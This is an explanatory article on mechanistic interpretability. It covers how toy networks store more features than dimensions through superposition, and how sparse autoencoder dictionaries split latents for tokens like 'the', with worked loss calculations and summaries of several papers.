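# Feature splitting and superposition in toy language models

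## What features, superposition and feature splitting are

Superposition and feature splitting are ideas from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internal numbers. Superposition lets a network store more properties of its input than it has dimensions, but the properties then interfere with each other somewhat. Feature splitting appears when researchers use a second network to separate those properties again. As the second network grows, a single unit for the word "the" is replaced by many, each for "the" in a particular kind of text. Some of this splitting may be due to the second network rather than to how the first one stores properties.

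### From a token to a prediction

A language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words (such as "the"), pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each position in the text then has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes every later layer as reading from that vector and adding its result to it.

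A one-layer transformer has two such steps. The first, attention, moves information between positions, so the vector at "the" can include information about earlier words. The second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies the running vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. This last operation is called the ReLU (rectified linear unit), and its outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. Another matrix turns these activations into an addition to the running vector. Finally, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

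Much of the evidence on splitting comes from a model of this kind, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its running vector has 128 numbers and its MLP layer has 512 neurons. Position aside, the lookup step gives "the" the same vector in a proof as in a recipe, so attention must supply any information that distinguishes the two before the neurons respond. Bricken and colleagues chose such a small model partly because the effects of its MLP layer on the logits are close to a plain sum, which makes it easy to work out how a given pattern of activity affects the prediction.

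### Features and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this token is 'the' in a mathematical passage". A more precise definition is hard to give. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". The second, any property that people can name, would exclude real features that nobody understands yet. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. Experiments on invented data avoid the problem because the experimenter builds the features into the data.

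The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and that the activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of those directions:

h = Σ f_i w_i

The vector h holds the activations, f_i is the strength of feature i on the present input (zero if the feature is absent), and w_i is its direction. Working out whether a passage is French may take a complicated computation. The hypothesis concerns only the form in which the answer sits in the vector. To read feature i back, a later part of the network can take the dot product of h with w_i, which measures how far h points along that direction. If all directions have length one, the result is

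w_i · h = f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j, summing over every other feature j.

The first term is the wanted value. The rest is interference, the false signal that other active features add because their directions overlap with w_i. Perpendicular directions have a dot product of zero, so they do not interfere, but a layer with m dimensions can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions.

Now take a layer with two dimensions and give it three features. Place their directions 120 degrees apart in the plane, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5. If the first feature is active at strength 1, it reads as 1 on its own direction and as −0.5 on the other two. A ReLU sets the two negatives to zero and leaves the right answer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, work through this case and note that recovery is exact at any strength,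 as long as only one feature is active. The trouble starts when features coincide:

| Active features | Readouts before the ReLU | Readouts after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two active features are each recovered at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, so no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no active features.

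How much this matters depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely the features are active. Suppose three features are each active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others. Of the inputs that activate any of them, only about one in a hundred activates more than one. If each feature is active half the time, more than half of those inputs do. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is on and the other is off, and the network only has to ignore a weak false signal. In simultaneous interference, both are on, and the network has the much harder task of registering both without mistaking their overlap for extra strength. For independent features, alternating interference falls in proportion to the features' frequency and simultaneous interference in proportion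 to its square, so sparsity reduces the harder kind faster. Features that are never active together cause no simultaneous interference. For example, a token that completes "social security" cannot also complete "prime factors", which is why the paper describes word sequences as unusually well suited to sharing dimensions.

The crowding has limits. Five directions spread evenly around the same plane each have a positive overlap of about 0.31 with each of their two neighbours, and a bare ReLU lets the resulting interference through. A network can remove this interference by subtracting a constant before the ReLU, but that also makes the true values too small.

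Spaces with more dimensions have much more room for features that overlap only slightly. An m-dimensional space holds only m perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with m. The Welch bound, a classical result in the survey by Shi and colleagues, is a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two of d directions in m dimensions: √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). For three directions in a plane the limit is 0.5, so no arrangement does better than the triangle. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions it is about 0.04. An actual arrangement may have more overlap than the limit, and small overlaps add up when many features are active together.

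*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value to a chosen accuracy. The second condition is needed because overlap alone does not make a useful code. Whether a code meets it can depend on the kind of decoder. For example, a network can store two on-off features in a single dimension by pointing them in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout then explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains 99% when each is active one time in a hundred. A linear test could therefore miss a feature that the network can read. Small networks learn such arrangements in training when features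 are sparse enough.

### Polysemantic neurons

One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Superposition leads to polysemantic neurons because a model with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. However, the presence of polysemantic neurons does not imply superposition.

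If two features each have their own neuron, their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now responds equally to either feature, so it looks polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, so the interference is still zero, and rotating back restores the original code. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, draw rotated and overlapping directions side by side. Each neuron receives some input from both features in both pictures, and only the angles between the directions distinguish the two cases.

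Rotation is a more plausible explanation for mixed responses in the residual stream than in an MLP layer. The residual stream has no special axes, because rotating it along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. We should therefore expect mixed responses along its axes with or without superposition. In an MLP layer, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which creates some pressure during training for features to align with neurons. A polysemantic neuron there is therefore better evidence of superposition.

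A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model predicts the next token perfectly in that case and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Establishing superposition requires counting the features in a whole layer.

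### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of a trained language model's features or their directions, so researchers have to estimate them. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called the dictionary. The autoencoder uses the language model's activations as training data and leaves the language model unchanged. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP layer.

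Call one of those vectors x. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes

z = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

It subtracts a learned offset b_d, which centres the data. Each row of the matrix W_e then tests the centred vector for one pattern. The second offset, b_e, can act as a threshold: where it is negative, a weak match stays below zero and the ReLU silences it. What comes out is a list z with one number per dictionary entry, most of them zero. (Bricken and colleagues write f for this list; z keeps it apart from the feature strengths f_i.) The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector:

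x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Each column of W_d is a direction of length one. The decoder multiplies each active entry's direction by its activation, sums the results, and adds the offset back. An entry together with its activation and direction is called a latent. Many papers call it a feature, but Shi and colleagues prefer "latent" because whether these units match the model's features is still an open question.

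Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant λ that the researcher sets. It pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each vector with few active latents. The columns must have length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making fewer latents active.

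The penalty also makes the problem solvable. With thousands of latents and only 512 numbers in x, endless combinations would rebuild the same vector, and the penalty narrows them down by favoring those with few active latents. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues also did not want a very strong solver, since it might extract information from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. An encoder with one matrix and a ReLU is about as powerful as the model's own MLP layer.

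The L1 penalty shrinks activations even when the right latents are already active, so reconstructions come out too weak. Several later designs control sparsity differently. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each latent. In all of these, the researcher still chooses the number of latents beforehand.

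### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of several sizes to the same one-layer model. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent responds to "the" in mathematical prose and raises the logits of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the 16,384-latent dictionary, a narrower latent responds to "the" in writing about machine learning and raises the logits of "dataset" and "classifier". One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", in different contexts. Each of these latents seems to estimate a token-in-context feature, which is active on one token in one kind of text.

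Feature splitting occurs when several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. Together, the new latents cover roughly the same inputs as the old one. A larger dictionary can also gain latents for something the smaller one left out, but this is not splitting. Absorption, in which a general latent survives but does not activate on cases that a more specific latent covers, is not splitting either.

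Feature splitting happens to particular latents and need not affect a whole dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. They found that many latents in the small dictionaries reappear in all the larger ones.

### Two meanings of capacity

Explaining feature splitting as a network drawing finer distinctions when it has more room confuses two quantities that are both called "capacity". The first is the model width, the number of dimensions in the layer under study. The model's designer sets the width, and the features share it. Scherlis and colleagues use "capacity" in this sense, for the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets. These fractions can add up to no more than the width. In the triangle, each of the three features gets two-thirds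 of a dimension, for a total of two. The second quantity is the dictionary size, the number of latents that a researcher gives the autoencoder after the model has been trained. The number of features in the network is a third quantity, and nobody knows it.

Feature splitting got its name from a comparison in which Bricken and colleagues changed only the dictionary size, from 512 latents to 4,096 to 16,384. The model kept its 512 neurons and the same weights, so the increase in latents for "the" cannot reflect a change in how the model divides its space. At most, the additional latents reveal a division that already existed.

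Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the network holds clusters of similar features whose directions lie close together, so a small dictionary has to cover each cluster with one latent, while a larger one can distinguish the members. This is plausible for "the", where the narrower latents favour different next words. But the autoencoder's loss contains only reconstruction error and sparsity, and a finer division might lower that loss even if the network doesn't treat the pieces as separate. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical paper, discusses base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A small dictionary has one latent for base64, and a larger one has separate latents for its letters, its digits and the strings that encode ordinary text. The paper argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so these separate latents would appear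 even if the network had a general category of base64.

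## Networks trained on independent features: how rarity and importance decide what is stored

A plane has room for three features in directions 120 degrees apart, but that does not mean training would ever produce this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues tested whether it would by training very small networks on data with invented features, so they could check every feature against the trained weights. Much of the later theory of superposition starts from their model.

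### The 2022 experiment

Each input is a list of n numbers, x_1 to x_n, one per feature. A feature is active with probability p, and then takes a random value between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely. Otherwise it is zero. The features are independent, so knowing that one is active tells you nothing about the others. The network compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

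h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction of feature i. Its length is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if the network drops it. The second step uses the transpose of W, so the network reads each feature along the same direction in which it wrote it. The vector b holds one constant, or bias, per feature. A positive bias can output the average value of a feature the network has dropped, while a negative one can remove weak false signals.

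Training minimizes a weighted squared error:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

Elhage and colleagues chose I_i, the importance of feature i, to reflect that some features help with a real network's task much more than others. As a control, they trained the same network without the final ReLU, so that it was linear.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network always stored the five most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. When every feature was active on every input, the ReLU network did the same. As the features became rarer, the ReLU network began to store more than five. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, while the most important ones kept dimensions of their own. When features were very rare, all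 of them shared dimensions. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

A network representing five features of unequal importance in two dimensions stored two of them when all were always active. When each feature was active with probability p = 0.2, it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at p = 0.1 it stored all five as a pentagon. Several researchers, including groups at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, independently reproduced the basic results and reported this in comments that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper.

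### Benefit and interference

Why does the ReLU make such a difference? For independent features with equal variance, the loss of the linear network is, up to a constant factor,

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum is the loss from failing to store features fully, and Elhage and colleagues call a reduction in this loss the feature benefit. The second sum is the loss from interference. The probability p affects only the constant factor, so the best linear solution is the same at every level of sparsity.

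If a linear network stores two of three equally important features in two dimensions and drops the third, its loss is 1. Three directions of length one arranged in a triangle add nothing to the first sum, but their six ordered pairs, each with an overlap of −0.5, add 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 to the loss. Shortening the directions until each squared length is 2/3 lowers the total to 1, the minimum for a triangle. Storing the third feature therefore doesn't reduce the linear network's loss.

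For the ReLU network, it helps to sort the inputs by how many features are active. If features are rare enough, nearly all inputs have at most one. An input with no active features costs something only if a bias is positive. The inputs with one active feature, at full strength, cost

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

A negative overlap now adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU sets it to zero. The full-length triangle, which had a loss of 1.5 in the linear network, has zero loss on these inputs. A negative bias can also set small positive overlaps to zero. The remaining loss comes from interference between features that are active at the same time. For any given pair, this loss falls with p², while the loss from dropping a feature falls only with p.

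The argument does not depend on the ReLU. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, replaced it with an odd power, such as the cube. Cubing turns a false signal of 0.1 into 0.001 and leaves a true signal of 1 unchanged. They measured how much a network can reduce the loss compared with one that always outputs zero. Without superposition, or with a linear output, the reduction is at most of order p·m. They proved that with the k-th power, the best possible reduction is of order p·m^k if there are more than m^k features and the features are rarer than about one in m^k. For ten dimensions and the cube, that is a hundred times as much, up to constants that the proof does not determine. For more frequent features, their upper and lower bounds do not match. The proof also assumes equally important features with values symmetric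 around zero, and a network without biases, so it supports the findings of Elhage and colleagues but does not cover their exact model.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features that must share one dimension, and it can be worked out by hand. Each feature is active with probability p and uniform on [0, 1] when active, so its average value is p/2 and its average square is p/3.

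The network could store the first feature exactly and drop the second. Its best output for the second is then the constant p/2, and the expected squared error is the variance of that feature:

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

It could also store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias, so that h = x_1 − x_2. The outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact. Suppose both are active and x_1 is the larger. The first output is then too low by x_2, and the second is zero when it should be x_2. Each has an error equal to the smaller value. The average square of the smaller of two independent uniform numbers is 1/6, so the two errors together average 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², which gives an expected cost of

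p²/3

Opposite directions are better when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4. Dividing by p and collecting terms gives 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7.

| p | Drop one feature | Store both in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 |
| 4/7 | 0.1088 | 0.1088 |
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 |

At p = 0.1, dropping a feature increases the loss about nine times as much as sharing does, but at p = 1, sharing increases it four times as much as dropping. This is partly because a feature that is always active is easier to approximate by its average.

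The value 4/7 is specific to these two codes and this distribution of strengths. Lengthening both directions slightly reduces the opposite pair's error a little and moves the crossing to about 0.58. For features that are only on or off, Shi and colleagues put the crossing at 1/2 if the network outputs zero for the dropped feature, and it falls to 1/3 if the network outputs the average. The switch still occurs in all these cases because, when p is small, the error from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to p, while the error from the opposite pair is proportional to p².

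### The phase diagram

Importance enters the same calculation easily. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance I, with I at most 1. The opposite pair has an expected error of p²/6 on each feature, for a weighted cost of (1 + I)p²/6. Dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing wins when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

This gives a limit of 0.57 when the features are equally important, 0.44 when the second is half as important as the first, and 0.16 when it is a tenth as important. If the second feature is more important, the network would drop the first instead, and the same limits apply with the roles reversed.

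Elhage and colleagues mapped this case by varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature is active from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting diagram has three regions. When features are frequent, the dimension represents only the more important one, so the second feature has either no direction or the dimension to itself. When features are rare, the two share the dimension in opposite directions. The sharing region is widest where the features are equally important, as the formula predicts. The researchers also calculated a diagram from the losses of the three codes, and it looks much like the one from the trained networks. They describe the boundaries as phase changes because the best code switches abruptly where two loss curves cross.

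With three features in two dimensions, the network can also put the first two in an opposite pair along one dimension and give the third a dimension of its own. Whether a feature shares a dimension therefore depends partly on how important the other features are.

The boundaries are less sharp when the weights can take any value. In a comment on the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss of Elhage and colleagues' two-feature network without biases. The best weights move smoothly from storing one feature to storing an opposite pair, which explains a blurry patch where the three regions meet. McGrath also found a fourth arrangement, for frequent features that are both important. The network stores both in the same direction, with weights of about 1/√2, and outputs the average of their two values for each. For equally important features, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as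 when the network drops one feature with the help of a bias. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. The general pattern is therefore better supported than the position of any boundary.

### When one feature is rarer than the rest

So far all the features have been equally rare. Real features surely differ in rarity, and making only one feature rarer has a different effect from making them all rarer.

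Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five equally important features in a plane, with each feature active on 5% of inputs. In the best solution, the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. They then varied the frequency of one feature. The other directions moved away from it when it was more frequent and closer to it when it was rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed to one where the other four features formed two opposite pairs and the rare feature had no direction.

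A rough calculation explains the collapse. On inputs with one active feature, opposite pairs make no error, but a pentagon does because neighboring directions overlap by 0.31. Suppose the bias is just large enough to cancel this interference and the directions are just long enough for a feature of strength 1 to come out correctly. Weaker values then come out too low, and values below 0.31 come out as zero. The pentagon's average squared error is about 0.032 whenever a feature is active, compared with 0.333 for a dropped feature. Keeping the fifth feature therefore reduces the error by about 0.30 each time it is active, but adds 0.032 each time one of the other four is active. The two effects balance when the fifth feature is about 2.4 times rarer than the others, which is close to the experimental value.

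The network therefore stores more features when all of them are rare, because sharing dimensions then adds little error. But if one feature is rarer than the rest, storing it brings little benefit, and most of the added error falls on the more frequent features.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They trained the model at different widths on 10,000 equally important features. In one series, an average of 50 features were active at a time. Narrow networks stored some features at nearly equal lengths and dropped the rest, even though all the features had identical statistics. The number stored always exceeded the width. Wider networks stored more features, up to a critical width at which they stored them all.

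The critical width reflects a simple trade. Dropping a feature costs the same whatever the width. Storing it exposes it to interference, which increases with the number of active features and decreases with the width. Guo and colleagues calculate that the two costs balance at a width that grows as

E log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features. The theory treats interference as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, but its predictions match the trained networks well. Elhage and colleagues had obtained the same formula as a lower limit on width, from the mathematics of recovering sparse signals.

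When Guo and colleagues gave the features unequal frequencies, the frequent ones were more likely to get a direction and took up more of the space. In their theory, a network adds features from the most frequent to the rarest as it widens. If language models behave similarly, a rare token-in-context feature would be among the last a model stores, unless it were unusually important for prediction.

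### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much space a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature. The denominator adds up how much all the features overlap with its direction. A stored feature that is perpendicular to all the others has D_i = 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, the two other features each add 0.25 to the denominator, so D_i = 1/1.5 = 2/3. This is the capacity that Scherlis and colleagues use.

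The main experiment with this measure used 400 features and 30 dimensions. All the features were equally important and equally rare, and the researchers varied only p. They plotted the average number of dimensions per stored feature, m/‖W‖²_F, where ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squared lengths and roughly equals the number of stored features. As features became rarer, the curve fell unevenly, with flat stretches at 1 and 1/2. The stretch at 1/2 covered a wide range of p. There, the network stored about 60 of the 400 features, arranged in opposite pairs, and dropped the rest.

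The dimensionalities of individual features showed more structure. They clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction matched a shape:

| Dimensionality | Arrangement | Features and dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 3 in 2 |
| 1/2 | Opposite pair | 2 in 1 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 5 in 2 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism | 8 in 3 |
| 0 | Not stored | none |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to be as far apart as possible. This resemblance has a basis in the loss. If the stored directions all have length one and there are no biases, the one-feature loss penalizes directions that lie too close together.

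The shapes occupied mutually perpendicular parts of the space. Five points on an ordinary sphere, for example, spread out as a triangle around the equator with one point at each pole. Features in the experiment had 2/3 or 1/2 of a dimension each, as if the triangle's three features shared two dimensions and the two poles shared the third. Sharing all three dimensions equally among the five would have given each 3/5. Because the poles are perpendicular to the equator, they do not interfere with the triangle. Each feature therefore suffers interference from only a few others, which makes it less likely that several false signals add up.

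Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly a peculiarity of their set-up. Later work supports that caution. Shi and colleagues note that the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues tends to form one large shared block, whereas the ReLU model forms small shapes. The large networks of Guo and colleagues are also well described by many small overlaps spread over a whole layer, whose mean square is about 1/m.

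*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that m/‖W‖²_F requires the true directions, which nobody has for a real network, and that it changes if all the weights are multiplied by a constant. D_i also requires the true directions, but scaling the weights doesn't affect it because its numerator and denominator change by the same factor.

### Jumps during training

The same fractions appear while a network is still learning. In one run, Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionality of every feature until all of them had settled into opposite pairs. Some features jumped from one value to another and swapped places. The loss dropped abruptly at the same moments, by a little at the first jump and by more at the second. Based on these toy networks, they suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models are made up of many such small jumps, but they did not test this on a language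 model.

McGrath's calculation suggests a cause. For some combinations of rarity and importance, even the two-feature loss has two separate minima, so a network can stay in one before moving to the other. The better minimum can also be harder to reach. Elhage and colleagues had this problem with the pentagon. Training often ended in an arrangement that was not the best, so they had to fit each network several times and keep the result with the lowest loss. The features a network stores can therefore depend on how its training proceeds as well as on their rarity and importance.

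### What the spectral theory proves

In the 2022 experiments, the dimensionalities of all the features seemed to add up to the width whenever the network packed them efficiently, and the shapes occupied separate, perpendicular parts of the space. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the dimensionalities add up to the width, the features form perpendicular groups.

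The analysis uses the matrix F = WWᵀ. For any unit vector u, uᵀFu is the total squared overlap of all the features with u, so it measures how crowded that direction is. The denominator of D_i is this quantity for feature i's own direction. F turns and stretches most vectors, but it only multiplies each of its eigenvectors by a number, the eigenvalue.

The proof compares D_i with a second measure of a feature's share, its leverage score, ℓ_i = W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i. (If the directions do not span the whole space, a generalized inverse replaces F⁻¹.) It has three steps:

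1. The leverage scores of all the features always add up to the number of dimensions that the directions span, which is at most m.
2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖W_i‖⁴ ≤ (W_iᵀFW_i)(W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i). Rearranged, this says that D_i is at most ℓ_i, so the dimensionalities can add up to no more than m.
3. If they add up to exactly m, then D_i must equal ℓ_i for every feature. This happens only if every W_i is an eigenvector of F.

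Eigenvectors of F with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so features with different eigenvalues cannot interfere. Features with the same eigenvalue λ form a group that covers every direction of its subspace equally, called a tight frame. Each feature in the group has a dimensionality of ‖W_i‖²/λ. For example, three features might form an equilateral triangle in a plane while two others form an opposite pair along a perpendicular axis, all with length one. The eigenvalue is 3/2 in the plane and 2 along the axis, so the features have dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2 respectively, and the total is 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3.

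Parts of this were already known. Fred Zhang of UC Berkeley had pointed out the link to leverage scores in a comment on the 2022 paper. Shi and colleagues credit Scherlis and colleagues with showing that a network at the limit has tight frames in perpendicular blocks. Ivanov and colleagues add a way to identify the groups from the weights and a large test of the assumption.

That assumption, that the dimensionalities add up to the width, is based on observations of trained networks, and no theorem shows that training must lead to this result. Ivanov and colleagues checked it in 3,200 runs with 1,024 equally important features, at widths from 16 to 512 and activation probabilities from 1 down to 0.01. The total was always close to the width. The small shortfalls occurred mainly with very rare features, where some features spread over several eigenspaces instead of belonging to one. The theory's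 weakness for very rare features is a problem because many features of language are probably active less than 1% of the time.

The theorem also doesn't determine the shape. Every opposite pair has the eigenvalue 2, so 30 pairs in 30 dimensions count as one group, not thirty. The theorem requires only that the 60 directions crowd the space evenly, and many arrangements with no opposite pairs do. The preference for pairs must come from the ReLU, which ensures that negative interference causes no error when one feature is active. Ivanov and colleagues can identify particular shapes from further information about their symmetries. They also argue that these arrangements should be stable during training, but present this as a hypothesis.

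### From invented features to language

Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition too, with some neurons responding to one feature and others to several. They were much less certain that the shapes and the jumps would carry over. Several differences between the toy data and language could affect whether they do.

The toy network only has to copy its input, whereas an MLP layer computes something new. Elhage and colleagues partly addressed this difference by training a network to output the absolute value of each feature. If features don't share neurons, each one needs two ReLU neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When trained on 100 features that were rare enough, the 40-neuron network computed useful approximations for more than 40 of them. The neurons for the most important features tended to respond to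 only one feature each. A network can therefore compute with features in superposition as well as store them, although taking absolute values is still far simpler than predicting text.

Importance is also harder to define in a language model than in the toy model, where it is a fixed number for each feature. For example, the usefulness of a feature that marks a passage as mathematical depends on the current token and on what else the language model has stored.

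The independence of the features is a more serious difference. Two features for "the" in different kinds of text are never active together, and both imply that the token is "the". Independent features have neither property, so we cannot predict from these experiments whether related features would lie close together, far apart or in opposite directions. Correlations can change the result. When Prieto and colleagues trained similar networks on correlated features, the features formed a circle at small widths and opposite pairs only at larger widths.

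Finally, the experimenters fix the list of features before training. The network can store a feature, drop it or make it share space with others, but the data contain no broad feature to divide into narrower ones. When a wider toy network stores more, it adds features that a narrower one had dropped. A language model could have one direction for "the" and another for mathematical text, or a separate direction for the combination, but these alternatives don't arise in a toy network trained on independent features.

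## Networks trained on features that occur together: when they merge and when they separate

Features in text are rarely independent. A passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December, and a token in a French sentence is not also in a German one. Such relations affect which features can share dimensions with little interference. Elhage and colleagues began with the two simplest cases, in which features always occur together or never do.

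### Correlated and anticorrelated sets

Elhage and colleagues kept their toy network and changed only the data. In a correlated set, one random draw decides whether all the features are active or all are zero, but the strength of each active feature is independent. The researchers had in mind something like an image classifier, where fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together, as do corners, windows and doors. In an anticorrelated set, all the features are usually zero, and otherwise only one, picked at random, takes a value between 0 and 1.

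*Toy Models of Superposition* describes small networks trained on sets of correlated features, which tend to occur together, or anticorrelated features, which tend not to. The first networks had only two dimensions so that the feature directions could be plotted. Correlated features got perpendicular directions when there was room. With less room, their directions lay close together, which made the interference between them positive. With less room still, the features merged into one direction that represented their sum. Anticorrelated features tended to share dimensions, preferably by pointing in opposite directions.

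Two features and one dimension are enough to see most of the reasons. The table gives the expected squared error each time the pair is active, for strengths uniform on [0, 1] and a network without biases:

| Code | Always active together | Never active together |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 1/3 | 0 |
| Same direction (merged) | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| One kept, one dropped | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Storing two features in opposite directions causes errors only when both are active, so it works without error for features that never occur together. If the features always occur together, it is no better than dropping one of them.

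If there is enough room, two features that are always active together can have directions separated by an angle. With the best choice of length, the error is about 0.036 when the directions are 60 degrees apart and about 0.083 at 120 degrees, which is no better than merging. The overlap is equally large in both cases, but at 60 degrees the interference is positive, which is easier to correct. Each feature's partner always adds something to its readout, so shorter directions bring the total back to about the right size. At 120 degrees the interference is negative and pushes weak values below zero, where the ReLU sets them to zero.

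The tendency towards perpendicular directions was strong enough that, in a larger network with two correlated sets, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, although the network stored more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. If language models have such bases, a researcher studying only one narrow kind of text could ignore superposition and use simpler methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Elhage and colleagues doubt that this approach would be enough for claims about a model's safety, which have to hold for every kind of input.

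### Merging and its reverse

The merged code in the table deserves a closer look. Let a and b be the strengths of two features that are always active together, with one dimension free to store them. When they are active, their average squared signal is

E[a² + b²] = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3

If the network keeps only a, it preserves 1/3, which is half of this. If it keeps their sum, scaled to a direction of length one, it preserves

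E[((a + b)/√2)²] = (1/3 + 1/3 + 2 × 1/4)/2 = 7/12

The sum, (a + b)/√2, accounts for 7/8 of the total average square. The difference, (a − b)/√2, accounts for the remaining 1/8, with an average square of 1/12. The network outputs (a + b)/2 for both features, so the output shows that the pair is present but not which feature is stronger. In PCA terms, the network keeps the first principal component and discards the second.

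With a bias, dropping one feature gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4 per input, as it did for independent features, while merging the two gives p/12. At p = 0.1 these losses are 0.031 and 0.008. At p = 1 they are equal, because two features that are active on every input, with independent strengths, are independent.

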